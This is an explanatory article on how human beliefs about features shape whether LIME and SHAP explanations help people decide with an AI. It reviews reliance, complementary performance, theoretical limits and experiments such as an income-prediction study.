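# Measuring human intuitions before designing AI explanations for joint decisions

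## Deciding with an AI prediction and a list of important features

In AI-assisted decision-making, a machine-learning model makes a prediction about a case, and a person sees the prediction before making the final decision. A bank employee might judge a loan application this way, or a radiologist might assess an X-ray. Many of the models are too complex to interpret directly, so designers often show an explanation with the prediction, most commonly a list of the features that influenced it most. They hope the list will let the person tell a sound prediction from a faulty one. Whether it can depends a good deal on what the person already believes about those features, and designers have to measure those beliefs to know what they are.

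A feature is one named fact about the case that the model takes as input. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) ran a typical experiment on loan decisions. Each participant saw an application with eleven features, such as the applicant's income. Most participants also saw the AI's prediction (accept or reject), its confidence in that prediction, and its accuracy of about 83% on applications outside its training data. Some of them also got an explanation. The participant then accepted or rejected the application, and Cau and Spano compared the decision with the correct answer on record. Other experimenters ask for an unaided answer before revealing the prediction, which makes it easier to see who changed their mind.

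### What LIME and SHAP put in front of the person

A feature-importance explanation shows how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. SHAP and LIME are two of the best-known methods for producing these explanations, and both can work without access to the model's internals.

*Shapley Values*, a chapter of an online textbook, has a convenient case. A model predicts apartment prices. Its average prediction is €310,000, but for one apartment it predicts €300,000. The apartment measures 50 square metres, lies on the second floor, has a park nearby and comes with a ban on cats. Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates, split the gap of −€10,000 among these four facts. The park contributes +€30,000, the area +€10,000, the floor nothing and the cat ban −€50,000. Starting from the average, the sum comes out exactly:

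310,000 + 30,000 + 10,000 + 0 − 50,000 = 300,000

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and made this adding-up part of its definition. If $g(x)$ is the AI's prediction for case $x$, $\phi_0$ the average prediction and $\phi_i$ the contribution of feature $i$, then

$$g(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

for a model with $M$ features. The hard part is finding each $\phi_i$, because the effect of one feature can depend on the others. SHAP deals with this by averaging. Take any set $S$ of the other features, and let $v(S)$ be the prediction one would expect from the model knowing only the features in $S$. Adding feature $i$ changes that expectation by some amount, and the contribution of $i$ is a weighted average of those changes over every possible $S$:

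$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the full set of features. For the cat ban there are eight such sets, running from no other features to all three. The textbook chapter works through the set that contains the park and the area. It borrows the missing facts from another apartment, drawn at random, and the model then predicts €320,000 without the ban and €310,000 with it, a change of −€10,000. Many such draws, over all eight sets, go into the final −€50,000.

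LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains a prediction differently. It makes many copies of the case with some components removed, collects the model's prediction for each copy, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Copies close to the original count for more. The sum is limited to a handful of features, and their weights are the explanation. For the apartment, LIME might list just the cat ban, with a minus, and the park, with a plus. Lundberg and Lee showed that the two methods share the same additive form, but that LIME's usual settings do not guarantee contributions that add up to the prediction. The textbook chapter suggests that LIME may suit lay readers better because its list is shorter.

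Both methods yield a sign as well as a size for each feature, but designers do not always display the sign. In a medical example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu. "Sneeze" and "headache" appear in green as evidence for the prediction, and "no fatigue" appears in red as evidence against it. If all three were yellow, a doctor would know which symptoms mattered but would have to guess whether each one counted for or against flu. The picture explanations in the same paper show the patches that count towards the predicted class and grey out the rest, so users cannot see which patches count against it. In the apartment example, a plain highlight on "cats banned" would look the same whether the model subtracted €50,000 for the ban or added it.

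Signed bars are still easy to misread. The +€10,000 for area means that 50 square metres raised this prediction relative to a comparison set of apartments, and a different comparison set can produce different bars. It does not mean that a larger apartment would get a higher prediction. More importantly, the bars describe only the model and don't show whether a ban on cats really lowers what buyers pay.

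### Reliance and complementary performance

Reliance means following the AI's prediction. A person over-relies by following it when it is wrong and under-relies by rejecting it when it is right. Cau and Spano measured reliance simply as whether the participant's decision matched the AI's, and they found both over-reliance and under-reliance. On one application, the AI was wrong with high confidence, and 85.4% of participants followed its prediction. On another, it was right with low confidence, and 55.8% rejected its prediction.

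Complementary performance is a demanding standard that requires the person and the AI together to be more accurate than either alone. Some researchers call this synergy. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is common.

| Who decides | Correct decisions | Against the person alone | Against the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 65% | – | −15 points |
| AI alone | 80% | +15 points | – |
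| Person with AI | 76% | +11 points | −4 points |

The person gains 11 points by working with the AI, but the pair still scores 4 points below the AI alone. If only accuracy matters, it would be better to let the AI decide alone. Researchers who compared only the first and last rows would miss this and report a success.

For a yes-or-no decision, the effect of reliance on complementary performance is easy to calculate. Compared with the AI alone, the pair gains one correct decision each time the person rejects a wrong prediction and loses one each time the person rejects a right one. The AI above is wrong in 20 of 100 cases. If the person rejects 6 of those 20 wrong predictions and 10 of the 80 right ones, the pair makes 80 + 6 − 10 = 76 correct decisions. The pair gets more than 80 right only if the person rejects more wrong predictions than right ones, even though there are four times as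 many right ones to reject by mistake. An explanation that only makes people follow the AI more often can raise the pair to 80 correct decisions at most.

### What the person brings

To reject the AI's wrong predictions, the person needs some knowledge of the task. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) use "intuition" broadly to mean the beliefs and rules of thumb, correct or not, that people bring to a decision from knowledge, experience or pattern recognition. A radiologist, for example, knows where to look on an X-ray and may form a quick opinion before seeing any AI output.

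Two parts of human intuition matter most for feature lists, both from a theoretical framework by Chen, Feng, Sharma and Tan. A relevance belief concerns which features matter for the outcome and which matter more. Most people looking for an apartment believe that floor area matters a great deal to the price and the colour of the front door hardly at all. A mechanism belief concerns how a feature relates to the outcome, in the simplest case whether the correlation is positive or negative. The same people believe that the price rises with the area. Someone can hold a relevance belief without a mechanism belief. A newcomer to a city may be sure that the price depends on which floor an apartment is on, but have no idea whether buyers there pay extra for the view or want a discount for the stairs.

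Someone who thinks pet rules barely affect prices has a reason to distrust a prediction in which the cat ban outweighs the park and the area combined. Someone with no opinion about pet rules has no belief to compare the prediction with. A third person may be confident but mistaken, and will reject a good prediction. The first person doubts that the ban is relevant, and a plain highlight would be enough to raise that doubt. To doubt the direction of the ban's effect, a person would need to see the sign. Chen, Feng, Sharma and Tan argue that this kind of explanation can expose an error only if the person has a correct belief about the task, because the explanation shows only how the model decides.

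### Why the results are a puzzle

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues stated the original expectation that people usually know something about the domain and can use that knowledge to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasoning behind it. They supported this with a good example. A text classifier that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either topic. Almost any reader has the relevance belief needed to see the problem.

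Results for everyday decisions have been much less encouraging. In the 2023 study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, 26 participants thought aloud while predicting incomes and classifying biographies. Feature-based explanations did not improve their decisions and increased over-reliance on the AI. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) still describes complementary performance as elusive.

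The largest pooled estimate of joint performance comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments) that AI agents keep up to date. Its October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI. The analysis included only generative AI, so these figures do not bear directly on LIME or SHAP displays. But the same team's 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, showed the same pattern, with a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.23 against the better of the two. In the 2026 data, explanations were associated with larger gains over the person alone. That finding is exploratory,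 and it would also appear if explanations only made people comply more with a strong AI.

A better test of explanations compares people who see a prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles on classification tasks. Predictions with explanations raised performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support, but by only 0.09 compared with the prediction alone, so most of the benefit comes from the prediction. The 0.09 may be an overestimate, because the estimate was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in those with a low risk. Feature-attribution explanations, which include LIME and SHAP, had an estimated gain of 0.11, with no reliable difference from other types.

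Explanations can change people's confidence and how often they follow an AI without a measurable gain in accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then an explanation. The prediction raised their accuracy to 49.8%, well below the 76% that the experimenters had quoted for the AI. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people followed the AI more often when they saw neutral explanations written by a language model than when they saw the prediction alone, with no significant effect on accuracy.

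Cau and Spano had expected feature-based explanations to do best. They divided 288 participants among six conditions: no AI, a prediction alone, or a prediction with one of four types of explanation. One type was a chart of signed SHAP bars, green for accepting the loan and purple for rejecting it. After eight practice applications with the correct answers revealed, participants decided eight more without feedback. The estimated effect of the SHAP bars on accuracy was positive (p = .035), but it did not meet the threshold of .01 that Cau and Spano had set because they were testing several hypotheses. This result does not rule out a benefit. Joint accuracy was poor, averaging about 52% across the figures they list for the eight applications, while the AI was right on five of the eight, or 62.5%. Cau and Spano had deliberately chosen more AI errors than usual. Participants rated their experience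 with loan approval at 1.83 on a five-point scale, so perhaps few of them had firm beliefs to compare with the bars, but Cau and Spano did not measure that.

In a related analysis, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) combined part of the loan data with a study of job applications. When the AI was right, people who saw feature bars had 1.46 times the odds of deciding correctly compared with people who saw rules or summaries of the model. On those trials, deciding correctly meant agreeing with the AI, so the result could reflect better judgement or more compliance. The comparison also had no group that saw the prediction alone.

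The results may be weak partly because participants rarely get the chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had any condition in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the human–AI pair performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.3, but it rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback could plausibly help people form the beliefs they lacked at the start, or simply learn how often the AI is right. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the comparison cannot show whether feedback caused the difference.

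## Working out whether an explanation can add anything

Before measuring anyone's beliefs, a designer can calculate how often a person's doubts about the AI need to be right. The invented AI is again right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. This time, the person chooses the opposite answer in 20 cases where the explanation looks wrong to them, and follows the AI in the rest. If 12 of those 20 predictions are errors, the person corrects 12 and spoils 8, so the pair makes 80 + 12 − 8 = 84 correct decisions. If only 4 are errors, the pair makes 80 + 4 − 16 = 68.

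In general, let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $n$ the share of cases in which the person overrules it, and $q$ the share of those overruled predictions that are errors. Joint accuracy is then

$$a+nq-n(1-q)=a+n(2q-1)$$

The second term on the right is positive only if $q$ is above ½, so overruling helps only when more than half of the suspected cases are errors. The rate of overruling alone is a poor guide to joint accuracy. In an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, but joint accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

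Getting more than half of the overrulings right is harder than it sounds. Someone who overruled 20 of the 100 cases at random would catch 4 errors on average, because 20% of all predictions are wrong. The expected score from doubts unrelated to the AI's errors is therefore 68%. To break even, an explanation has to look wrong four times as often for wrong predictions (10 of 20) as for right ones (10 of 80). In the 84% case, it looked wrong six times as often. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the break-even ratio would be 19.

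With more than two possible answers, the target rises again, because a person who correctly rejects a prediction can still pick another wrong answer. If the person then finds the right answer with probability $h$, overruling the AI improves accuracy only when $q$ is above $1/(1+h)$. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an example with 1,000 image categories and an AI that is right 10% of the time. Avery and Blake can both tell perfectly when the AI is right. Avery's accuracy rises from 80% alone to 82% with the AI, and Blake's rises from 50% to 55%. If they couldn't tell perfectly, overruling would help Avery only if more than about 56% of the rejected predictions were errors, and Blake only if more than about 67% were.

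### A framework for what the person knows

Where could doubts of that quality come from? Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, built a formal framework to answer this. It starts with three functions that exist whether or not a person is looking. The task decision boundary $f$ links each case to its correct answer. The model decision boundary $g$ links each case to the AI's prediction. Model error $z$ equals 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree:

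$$z(X)=\mathbb{1}[f(X)\neq g(X)]$$

The person has an approximation of each function, which may be poor. A superscript $H$ marks the person's version.

| | Function | Value for one case | Person's version of the function | Person's judgement of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | $f$ | $Y$ | $f^H$ | $Y^H$ |
| AI's prediction | $g$ | $\hat Y$ | $g^H$ | $\hat Y^H$ |
| Whether the AI is wrong | $z$ | $Z$ | $z^H$ | $Z^H$ |

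$H$ on its own stands for the person's task-specific intuitions, which shape all three approximations. Methods such as LIME and SHAP compute the explanation, $E$, from $g$ and the case, without using the correct answer.

Chen, Feng and colleagues arrange these quantities in a causal diagram, with arrows from each quantity to the ones it influences. At first, the links among the person's three judgements are ambiguous. A loan officer might decide that an applicant will default and infer that the AI is wrong to predict repayment. Or the officer might sense that the AI is wrong and infer that the applicant will default. The framework narrows the possibilities with an operator called "show", which makes a quantity visible to the person. When the person sees the AI's prediction, written $show(\hat Y)$, the operator sets $\hat Y^H=\hat Y$ and removes every other influence on that judgement, because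 the person no longer has to guess the prediction.

Applying the same operator to the correct answer, $show(Y)$, represents a person who already knows the task perfectly, as is assumed in an emulation task. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) had earlier placed emulating and discovering at two ends of a continuum. Object recognition is an emulation task because people's own labels serve as the correct answers and the AI imitates them. Anyone who sees the prediction can compare it with the answer they know and will catch every error, so an explanation cannot add anything to that decision. Judging whether a defendant will reoffend or whether a hotel review is fake is a discovery task, because the facts decide the answer and people do not know it in advance. They see $\hat Y$ but don't know $Y$, so they cannot work out $Z$.

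### The two theorems and the alien

Theorem 1 applies when the person does not see the prediction. An explanation derived from $g$ alone can then improve the person's understanding of the model, which means raising the correlation between $\hat Y^H$ and $\hat Y$. This is possible because the explanation and the prediction both come from $g$, so the explanation provides information about the prediction.

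Theorem 2 applies to the usual arrangement, in which the person sees the model's prediction. An explanation derived from $g$ alone then cannot improve the person's understanding of the correct answer or of the model's error beyond what the prediction already gives. Chen, Feng and colleagues draw the corollary that complementary performance is impossible in discovery tasks without extra assumptions about human intuitions.

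To see why, hold the case and the model fixed. LIME or SHAP would then produce the same explanation whatever the correct answer turned out to be. Seeing the explanation therefore cannot change the odds of an error:

$$P(Z=1\mid X,g,E)=P(Z=1\mid X,g)$$

This independence follows from the causal diagram, where every path from $E$ to $Y$ or $Z$ runs through the case or the model. The proof also assumes that $\hat Y$ is the best prediction $g$ can give. A person with no intuitions about the task can then do no better than follow the AI every time, which gives the pair the same score as the AI alone.

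The paper's example is an alien that sorts texts by topic without understanding any human language. The AI labels a text "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the AI associates that string of symbols with that label. But it doesn't know what sport is, or whether "basketball" is a good reason for the label, so it cannot tell a right prediction from a wrong one.

Few people are in the alien's position, so explanations may still help. But the theorem implies that nobody can conclude that an explanation will help without naming a belief that would make people doubt wrong predictions more than right ones. If nobody on the project can name such a belief for loan applications, they have no reason to expect the bars to do more than change how often people comply.

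The theorem also covers only one decision at a time, with fixed intuitions. It doesn't cover a developer looking for bugs in the model as a whole. LIME exposed such a bug in the religion classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined, although any reader could have judged each message unaided. The theorem also doesn't cover people who get feedback. An alien who learned the correct answer after every case could gradually learn which highlighted words go with errors, because the answers carry information about $f$.

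### Using old beliefs and teaching new ones

An explanation can let a person apply a belief they already hold to a prediction, even if it adds no new fact about the case. For example, a judge may hold the relevance belief that race should play no part in predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, but the judge cannot use that belief to assess a prediction until an explanation shows that the AI gave race a large weight. Similarly, a judge with the mechanism belief that education goes with less reoffending could doubt a prediction if the explanation shows that the AI counted the defendant's degree as a sign of risk.

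The connection raises accuracy only if the belief is related to the AI's actual errors. Chen, Feng and colleagues state this condition, but their experiment measured agreement with the AI, not accuracy. A judge could be right that race should not count, on grounds of fairness, even if predictions that use it are wrong no more often than others.

Explanations also expose some kinds of error more easily than others. A feature list shows what the AI used and usually gives little hint of what it missed. Lai, Carton and Tan (2020), in *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans*, describe an experiment on toxic online comments in which highlighted words reduced false alarms but increased the number of toxic comments that people let through. This is probably because people notice a harmless phrase marked as toxic, whereas an insult that the model overlooked gets no highlight.

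The other possibility is that the explanation teaches the person something new about the task. In the standard example, Lai, Liu and Tan used 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fakes by crowdworkers who had imagined a stay. A simple classifier told them apart with 86.3% accuracy, and one of the words it associated with fakes was "Chicago". Few people would guess this clue, which works because people who invent a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention more specific places.

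Teaching such patterns is possible but slow. Lai, Liu and Tan gave some participants written guidelines and others ten worked examples with highlighted words. Participants then judged new reviews without help and were about 60% accurate, better than people without training but far below the classifier. With highlights and other help on screen, their accuracy passed 70%, still short of complementary performance. The researchers suggested that people need help to reason about why a feature matters. That seems right, because knowing only that "Chicago" is suspicious doesn't help someone judge reviews of hotels in Boston.

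"Chicago" also shows how activation can go wrong. Chen, Feng and colleagues first use the word as an example of a feature that people know to be irrelevant, so that a prediction relying on it is more likely to be wrong. A few paragraphs later they treat it as a real pattern that people could learn from, which is the accurate description for these hotel reviews. A reader who trusted the ordinary belief that the word is irrelevant would overrule many sound predictions and push the joint score down towards 68%, or below it. A reader who had learned the pattern would see the same explanation and have no reason to object.

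### How far the premises hold

The first premise, that $E$ contains nothing beyond $g$, holds for ordinary LIME and SHAP displays. Designers can make it false, for instance by adding the AI's error rate on similar cases. Even the alien could use that rate. If it learned that predictions with "basketball" highlighted were wrong 60% of the time, it would overrule them and be right more often.

The premise that the visible prediction is the best $g$ can give needs more care. It holds if the model outputs only a yes or no, but most models also produce a probability, which the label hides. Suppose an AI recommends accepting two loans, one with 55% confidence and the other with 95%. If its confidence is well calibrated, so that predictions made at 55% are right 55% of the time, the first recommendation is nine times as likely to be wrong as the second (45% against 5%). The probability therefore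 gives information about $Z$ that the label doesn't, and it comes from $g$ alone.

The alien still cannot benefit from the AI's confidence score. In a yes-or-no task, a calibrated AI's confidence in its own prediction never falls below 50%, so following even its least confident recommendation is at least as good as overruling it. Confidence scores become useful to someone who also has their own answer and some sense of how reliable it is. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who follows the AI whenever the worker's own chance of being right is below some cutoff. Expected accuracy rises with the cutoff until the cutoff equals the AI's accuracy, and then falls. By the same logic, a loan officer who is 70% sure that an applicant will default should overrule the AI if it disagrees with 55% confidence and follow it if it disagrees with 95% confidence, and the officer needs no list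 of features to decide this.

SHAP bars add up to the model's output, so when that output is a probability, participants can roughly infer the AI's confidence from them. If the comparison group sees only a label, an apparent benefit of the feature display may come from knowing the AI's confidence. Fok and Weld list three experiments in which people given explanations outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In all three, people given only predictions and confidence scores did too. Confidence can also mislead people, as when most of Cau and Spano's participants followed a confident but wrong prediction.

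The remaining premise is that people process information perfectly. Chen, Feng and colleagues treat this as an upper bound and acknowledge that they leave out psychological biases and any effect that seeing the prediction has on a person's intuitions. People can fall far short of this bound. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information that the researchers could identify, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. Decisions that people made after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%.

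So an explanation might help someone who has all the necessary facts and knowledge but doesn't make full use of them. We can infer little about such a person from Theorem 2, but two other accounts start with this case.

### Making the answer cheap to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They compare this with a class of mathematical puzzles whose solutions can be very hard to find but are quick to check. Mazes are similar. If the AI's answer is only that a maze has a way out, the person has to solve the maze to check it. If the AI also draws the path, the person only has to check whether the line crosses a wall. A faulty path does not prove the answer wrong, though, because the maze may have another way out.

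Highlighted text can also work this way. Suppose someone asks an AI where Albert Einstein was born, and it answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. That sentence is enough to confirm the answer. Now suppose an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise does count in the film's favour, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The prediction is wrong even though the highlights match the reader's beliefs about relevance and direction.

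Fok and Weld call this problem "plausible but wrong". The opposite problem is a correct prediction with a bad explanation, which may lead the person to reject the prediction. Both appear in the 84% example. Of the AI's 20 errors, 8 go unnoticed because their explanations look fine, and 8 correct predictions have explanations that look wrong. Even a person who doesn't reject a correct prediction over its bad explanation has to solve the case from scratch, so the explanation saves no effort.

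Fok and Weld's review of published experiments fits the account well. In a table of 29 task-and-explanation pairings, they judge that the explanation allowed verification in five, and all five achieved complementary performance. Of the other 24, only three achieved it, and in those three confidence scores did as well as the explanations. They judge that none of the 18 entries described as feature importance allowed verification. This is suggestive, but Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves when the results were already published, and the five successes come from mazes and question answering, which differ from loan decisions in many ways besides verifiability.

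In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the effort part of this idea directly. Across five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

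The highlighted path measurably reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50), but not in the small and medium ones. Accuracy in the largest mazes also improved in an exploratory analysis. When the researchers wrote the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), over-reliance was higher than with the highlight and no different from seeing the suggestion alone. When they coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, the average rate of over-reliance was zero, though only 15 people saw that version. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced over-reliance. These results suggest that people check an explanation when the benefit justifies the effort.

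Every participant in the maze studies knew that a path may not cross a wall. Fok and Weld accept that verification depends on task knowledge of this kind, so their account is consistent with the central claim of Chen, Feng and colleagues and adds a condition about effort. The experiments held the necessary belief constant and varied the effort needed to apply it. With a loan application, the effort may be low, since eleven bars take a few seconds to read, but the bars show nothing comparable to a wall that would let a reader rule out a wrong answer. Some outcomes can't be checked at all. As Fok and Weld point out, two borrowers can submit identical applications and one repay while the other defaults, and no explanation of the application could distinguish them.

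The pair can improve without full verification, though. Doubts that are right 60% of the time are enough to lift the pair from 80 to 84 correct decisions. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verifiability as a matter of degree. They agree that an explanation can sometimes expose a fatal flaw, such as a cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, but they think such flaws are too rare to help much in most tasks.

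### Estimating the room for improvement

Decision theory offers a way to put numbers on these possibilities. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each correct answer occurs with each piece of information and always makes the best choice. Let $V$ be the information this person sees and $u(a,Y)$ the score for choosing $a$ when the correct answer is $Y$. Their expected score is

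$$R(V)=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,Y)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

No real person with the same information can do better on average. Guo, Ustun and Hullman then prove that an explanation is worthless to the ideal decision-maker:

$$R(X,\hat Y,E)=R(X,\hat Y)$$

Since $E$ is a function of the case and the prediction, anyone who uses those two perfectly learns nothing from $E$. If $X$ includes everything the model uses, they learn nothing from the prediction either.

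An explanation is therefore useless to the alien, who knows nothing about the task, and to the ideal decision-maker, who knows everything. Guo, Ustun and Hullman agree with Theorem 2 about the alien. A person with no prior information needs an explanation that directly gives information about the answer, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. They describe two kinds of people between these extremes who could benefit. One takes in the facts imperfectly, like a reader who misses the important words in a long review, and may find highlights easier to use than the full text. The other understands the facts but chooses carelessly or in a hurry, and can estimate whether the prediction is right by comparing the highlighted features with their own view of the task. In this second case, the explanation again activates existing beliefs, now as a shortcut for someone with limited time.

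The useful quantity for a designer is the gap between the ideal score and what people already achieve. Let $D$ be the decisions that people make without the explanation. The remaining room for improvement is $R(X)-R(D)$, where $R(D)$ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees only those decisions. The explanation could supply $R(D,E)-R(D)$ of this directly. Any further improvement has to come from the explanation helping people use the case itself. The analyst can estimate both quantities from past cases with known answers and a small pilot in which people decide without explanations. For text and images, the analyst has to group similar cases first, or the ideal decision-maker will memorise the answers and the estimated room for improvement will be too large.

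Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value. Word highlights from LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlights on randomly chosen words raised it by 7, with overlapping intervals, so much of the gain may have depended little on which words the AI used. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no information that people's decisions did not already reflect, and the changes in accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say their method would have predicted this failure, although they made the calculation after seeing the results.

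They also dispute the claim that an explanation has to be verifiable. A summary showing that the AI is unreliable on a certain kind of case can prompt people to rely on their own knowledge, even though it doesn't verify any individual answer. This matters most when the person has private information, meaning facts about the case that the AI lacks. Suppose a loan officer has heard that an applicant's employer is about to close. The officer has good reason to overrule the AI's recommendation if the bars show that it rests mainly on the applicant's income, but less reason if it rests mainly on savings. Without the bars, the officer could not tell how much the recommendation depended on the applicant's job.

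Researchers can detect private information before anyone designs a display. If an ideal decision-maker scores higher with the AI's input features and people's unaided decisions than with the features alone, people know something that the features leave out. Guo, Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in chest X-rays. Radiologists' reports and the predictions of five AI models each contained useful information that the other lacked. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) concludes more generally that an AI's value as an assistant depends on how useful its signal and the person's are together, so the most accurate AI is not necessarily the most helpful.

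Guo, Wu and colleagues tested this with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI. The researchers labeled two of the six features "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that participants had no beliefs about them. One AI used all six features, and another, nearly as accurate, used only the four that people could interpret. The six-feature AI reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points and the four-feature AI by 5.96, a small difference in the expected direction.

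The explanations made more of a difference. With the six-feature AI, ordinary SHAP values reduced errors by 5.88 points, about the same as the prediction without an explanation (5.96). A third group saw the SHAP values with highlights on the features that gave the AI information missing from people's own estimates, and their errors fell by 6.94 points. Theorem 2 does not cover those highlights, because the researchers computed them using the true prices and unaided estimates collected earlier from other people, as well as $g$.

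## Finding out which beliefs affect decisions

A designer cannot measure every belief a loan officer has about borrowers. Only beliefs that change what the officer does with the AI's prediction are worth measuring. Some researchers look for these by constructing cases that match or contradict a particular belief and counting how often people agree with the AI. Others listen to people reason aloud.

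### Eight constructed cases about income

Chen, Feng and colleagues constructed such cases for an experiment published with their theorems. The 242 participants guessed whether each of eight people earned more or less than $50,000 a year. For 136 participants, each profile showed the person's education and age, an AI prediction, and a highlight on whichever of the two features the AI had supposedly used. The highlight did not show whether that feature pointed to a higher or lower income. The researchers wrote the predictions and highlights themselves instead of using a real AI, so they could choose which beliefs each case would match.

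The researchers assumed that participants held a relevance belief (education matters more than age) and a mechanism belief (income rises with both). Of the eight people whose incomes participants predicted, four were in their mid-twenties with a master's degree, and four were in their late forties with only a middle-school education. Without any AI, a participant with both beliefs would go by education and predict a high income for the young graduates and a low one for the older people.

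| Case | Profile | AI's prediction | Highlight | Relevance belief | Mechanism belief | Agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Young, master's | High | Education | Supported | Supported | 85.71% |
| B | Older, middle school | Low | Education | Supported | Supported | 95.71% |
| C | Young, master's | Low | Age | Violated | Supported | 32.86% |
| D | Older, middle school | High | Age | Violated | Supported | 17.14% |
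| E | Young, master's | Low | Education | Supported | Violated | 28.57% |
| F | Older, middle school | High | Education | Supported | Violated | 15.71% |
| G | Young, master's | High | Age | Violated | Violated | 74.29% |
| H | Older, middle school | Low | Age | Violated | Violated | 92.86% |

In Case G, the least obvious one, the AI predicts a high income for a young graduate, as the participant would, but the highlight is on age. This clashes with the participant's relevance belief, that education matters more than age, and with their mechanism belief, that being young counts against a high income.

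On average, the 70 participants who held both beliefs agreed with the AI 90.71% of the time when the explanation supported both beliefs (A and B), 25.00% when it violated only relevance (C and D), 22.14% when it violated only mechanism (E and F), and 83.57% when it violated both (G and H).

Violating one belief lowers agreement far more than violating two because the predictions differ as well as the explanations. In cases C to F, the AI predicts the opposite of what the participant would have guessed. Someone who never looked at the highlight would also reject those predictions, so the explanation may not be the cause of the low agreement. In cases A, B, G and H, the AI predicts what the participant would have guessed, and only the highlight changes. Chen, Feng and colleagues point out that, of their planned comparisons, only the one among these four cases isolates the effect of the explanation.

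That effect is a drop of 7 percentage points (p = .017). The 70 participants agreed with the AI 127 times out of 140 when the highlight supported their beliefs, and 117 times when it didn't. Eight of those ten lost agreements came from the young graduates. Participants earned five cents per decision and one more cent if it was correct, so they had little reason to study the highlights.

The table also allows a comparison that the paper does not test, in which the prediction stays the same and the highlighted feature changes. In C and E, the AI predicts a low income for a young graduate, but one case highlights age and the other highlights education. D and F do the same for the older people. Agreement differed by about 3 points (25.00% against 22.14%). When a prediction contradicted their own guess, participants mostly rejected it whichever feature was highlighted.

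The experiment cannot separate relevance from mechanism either. When two features point in opposite directions and the prediction stays the same, moving the highlight from one to the other always changes both. A third feature would solve this. Suppose the profile of a young graduate also listed long working hours. Highlighting hours would conflict with the belief that education matters most, but would still fit a prediction of high income.

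The 7-point effect is also on agreement, not accuracy, because Chen, Feng and colleagues used made-up profiles and report no accuracy figures.

### Half the participants did not hold the assumed beliefs

Before the eight cases, the researchers asked the 136 participants which of the two features better predicts income and how income changes with each. Only 70 gave all three expected answers. The designers had expected ordinary beliefs about income, but nearly half of the participants did not share all of them.

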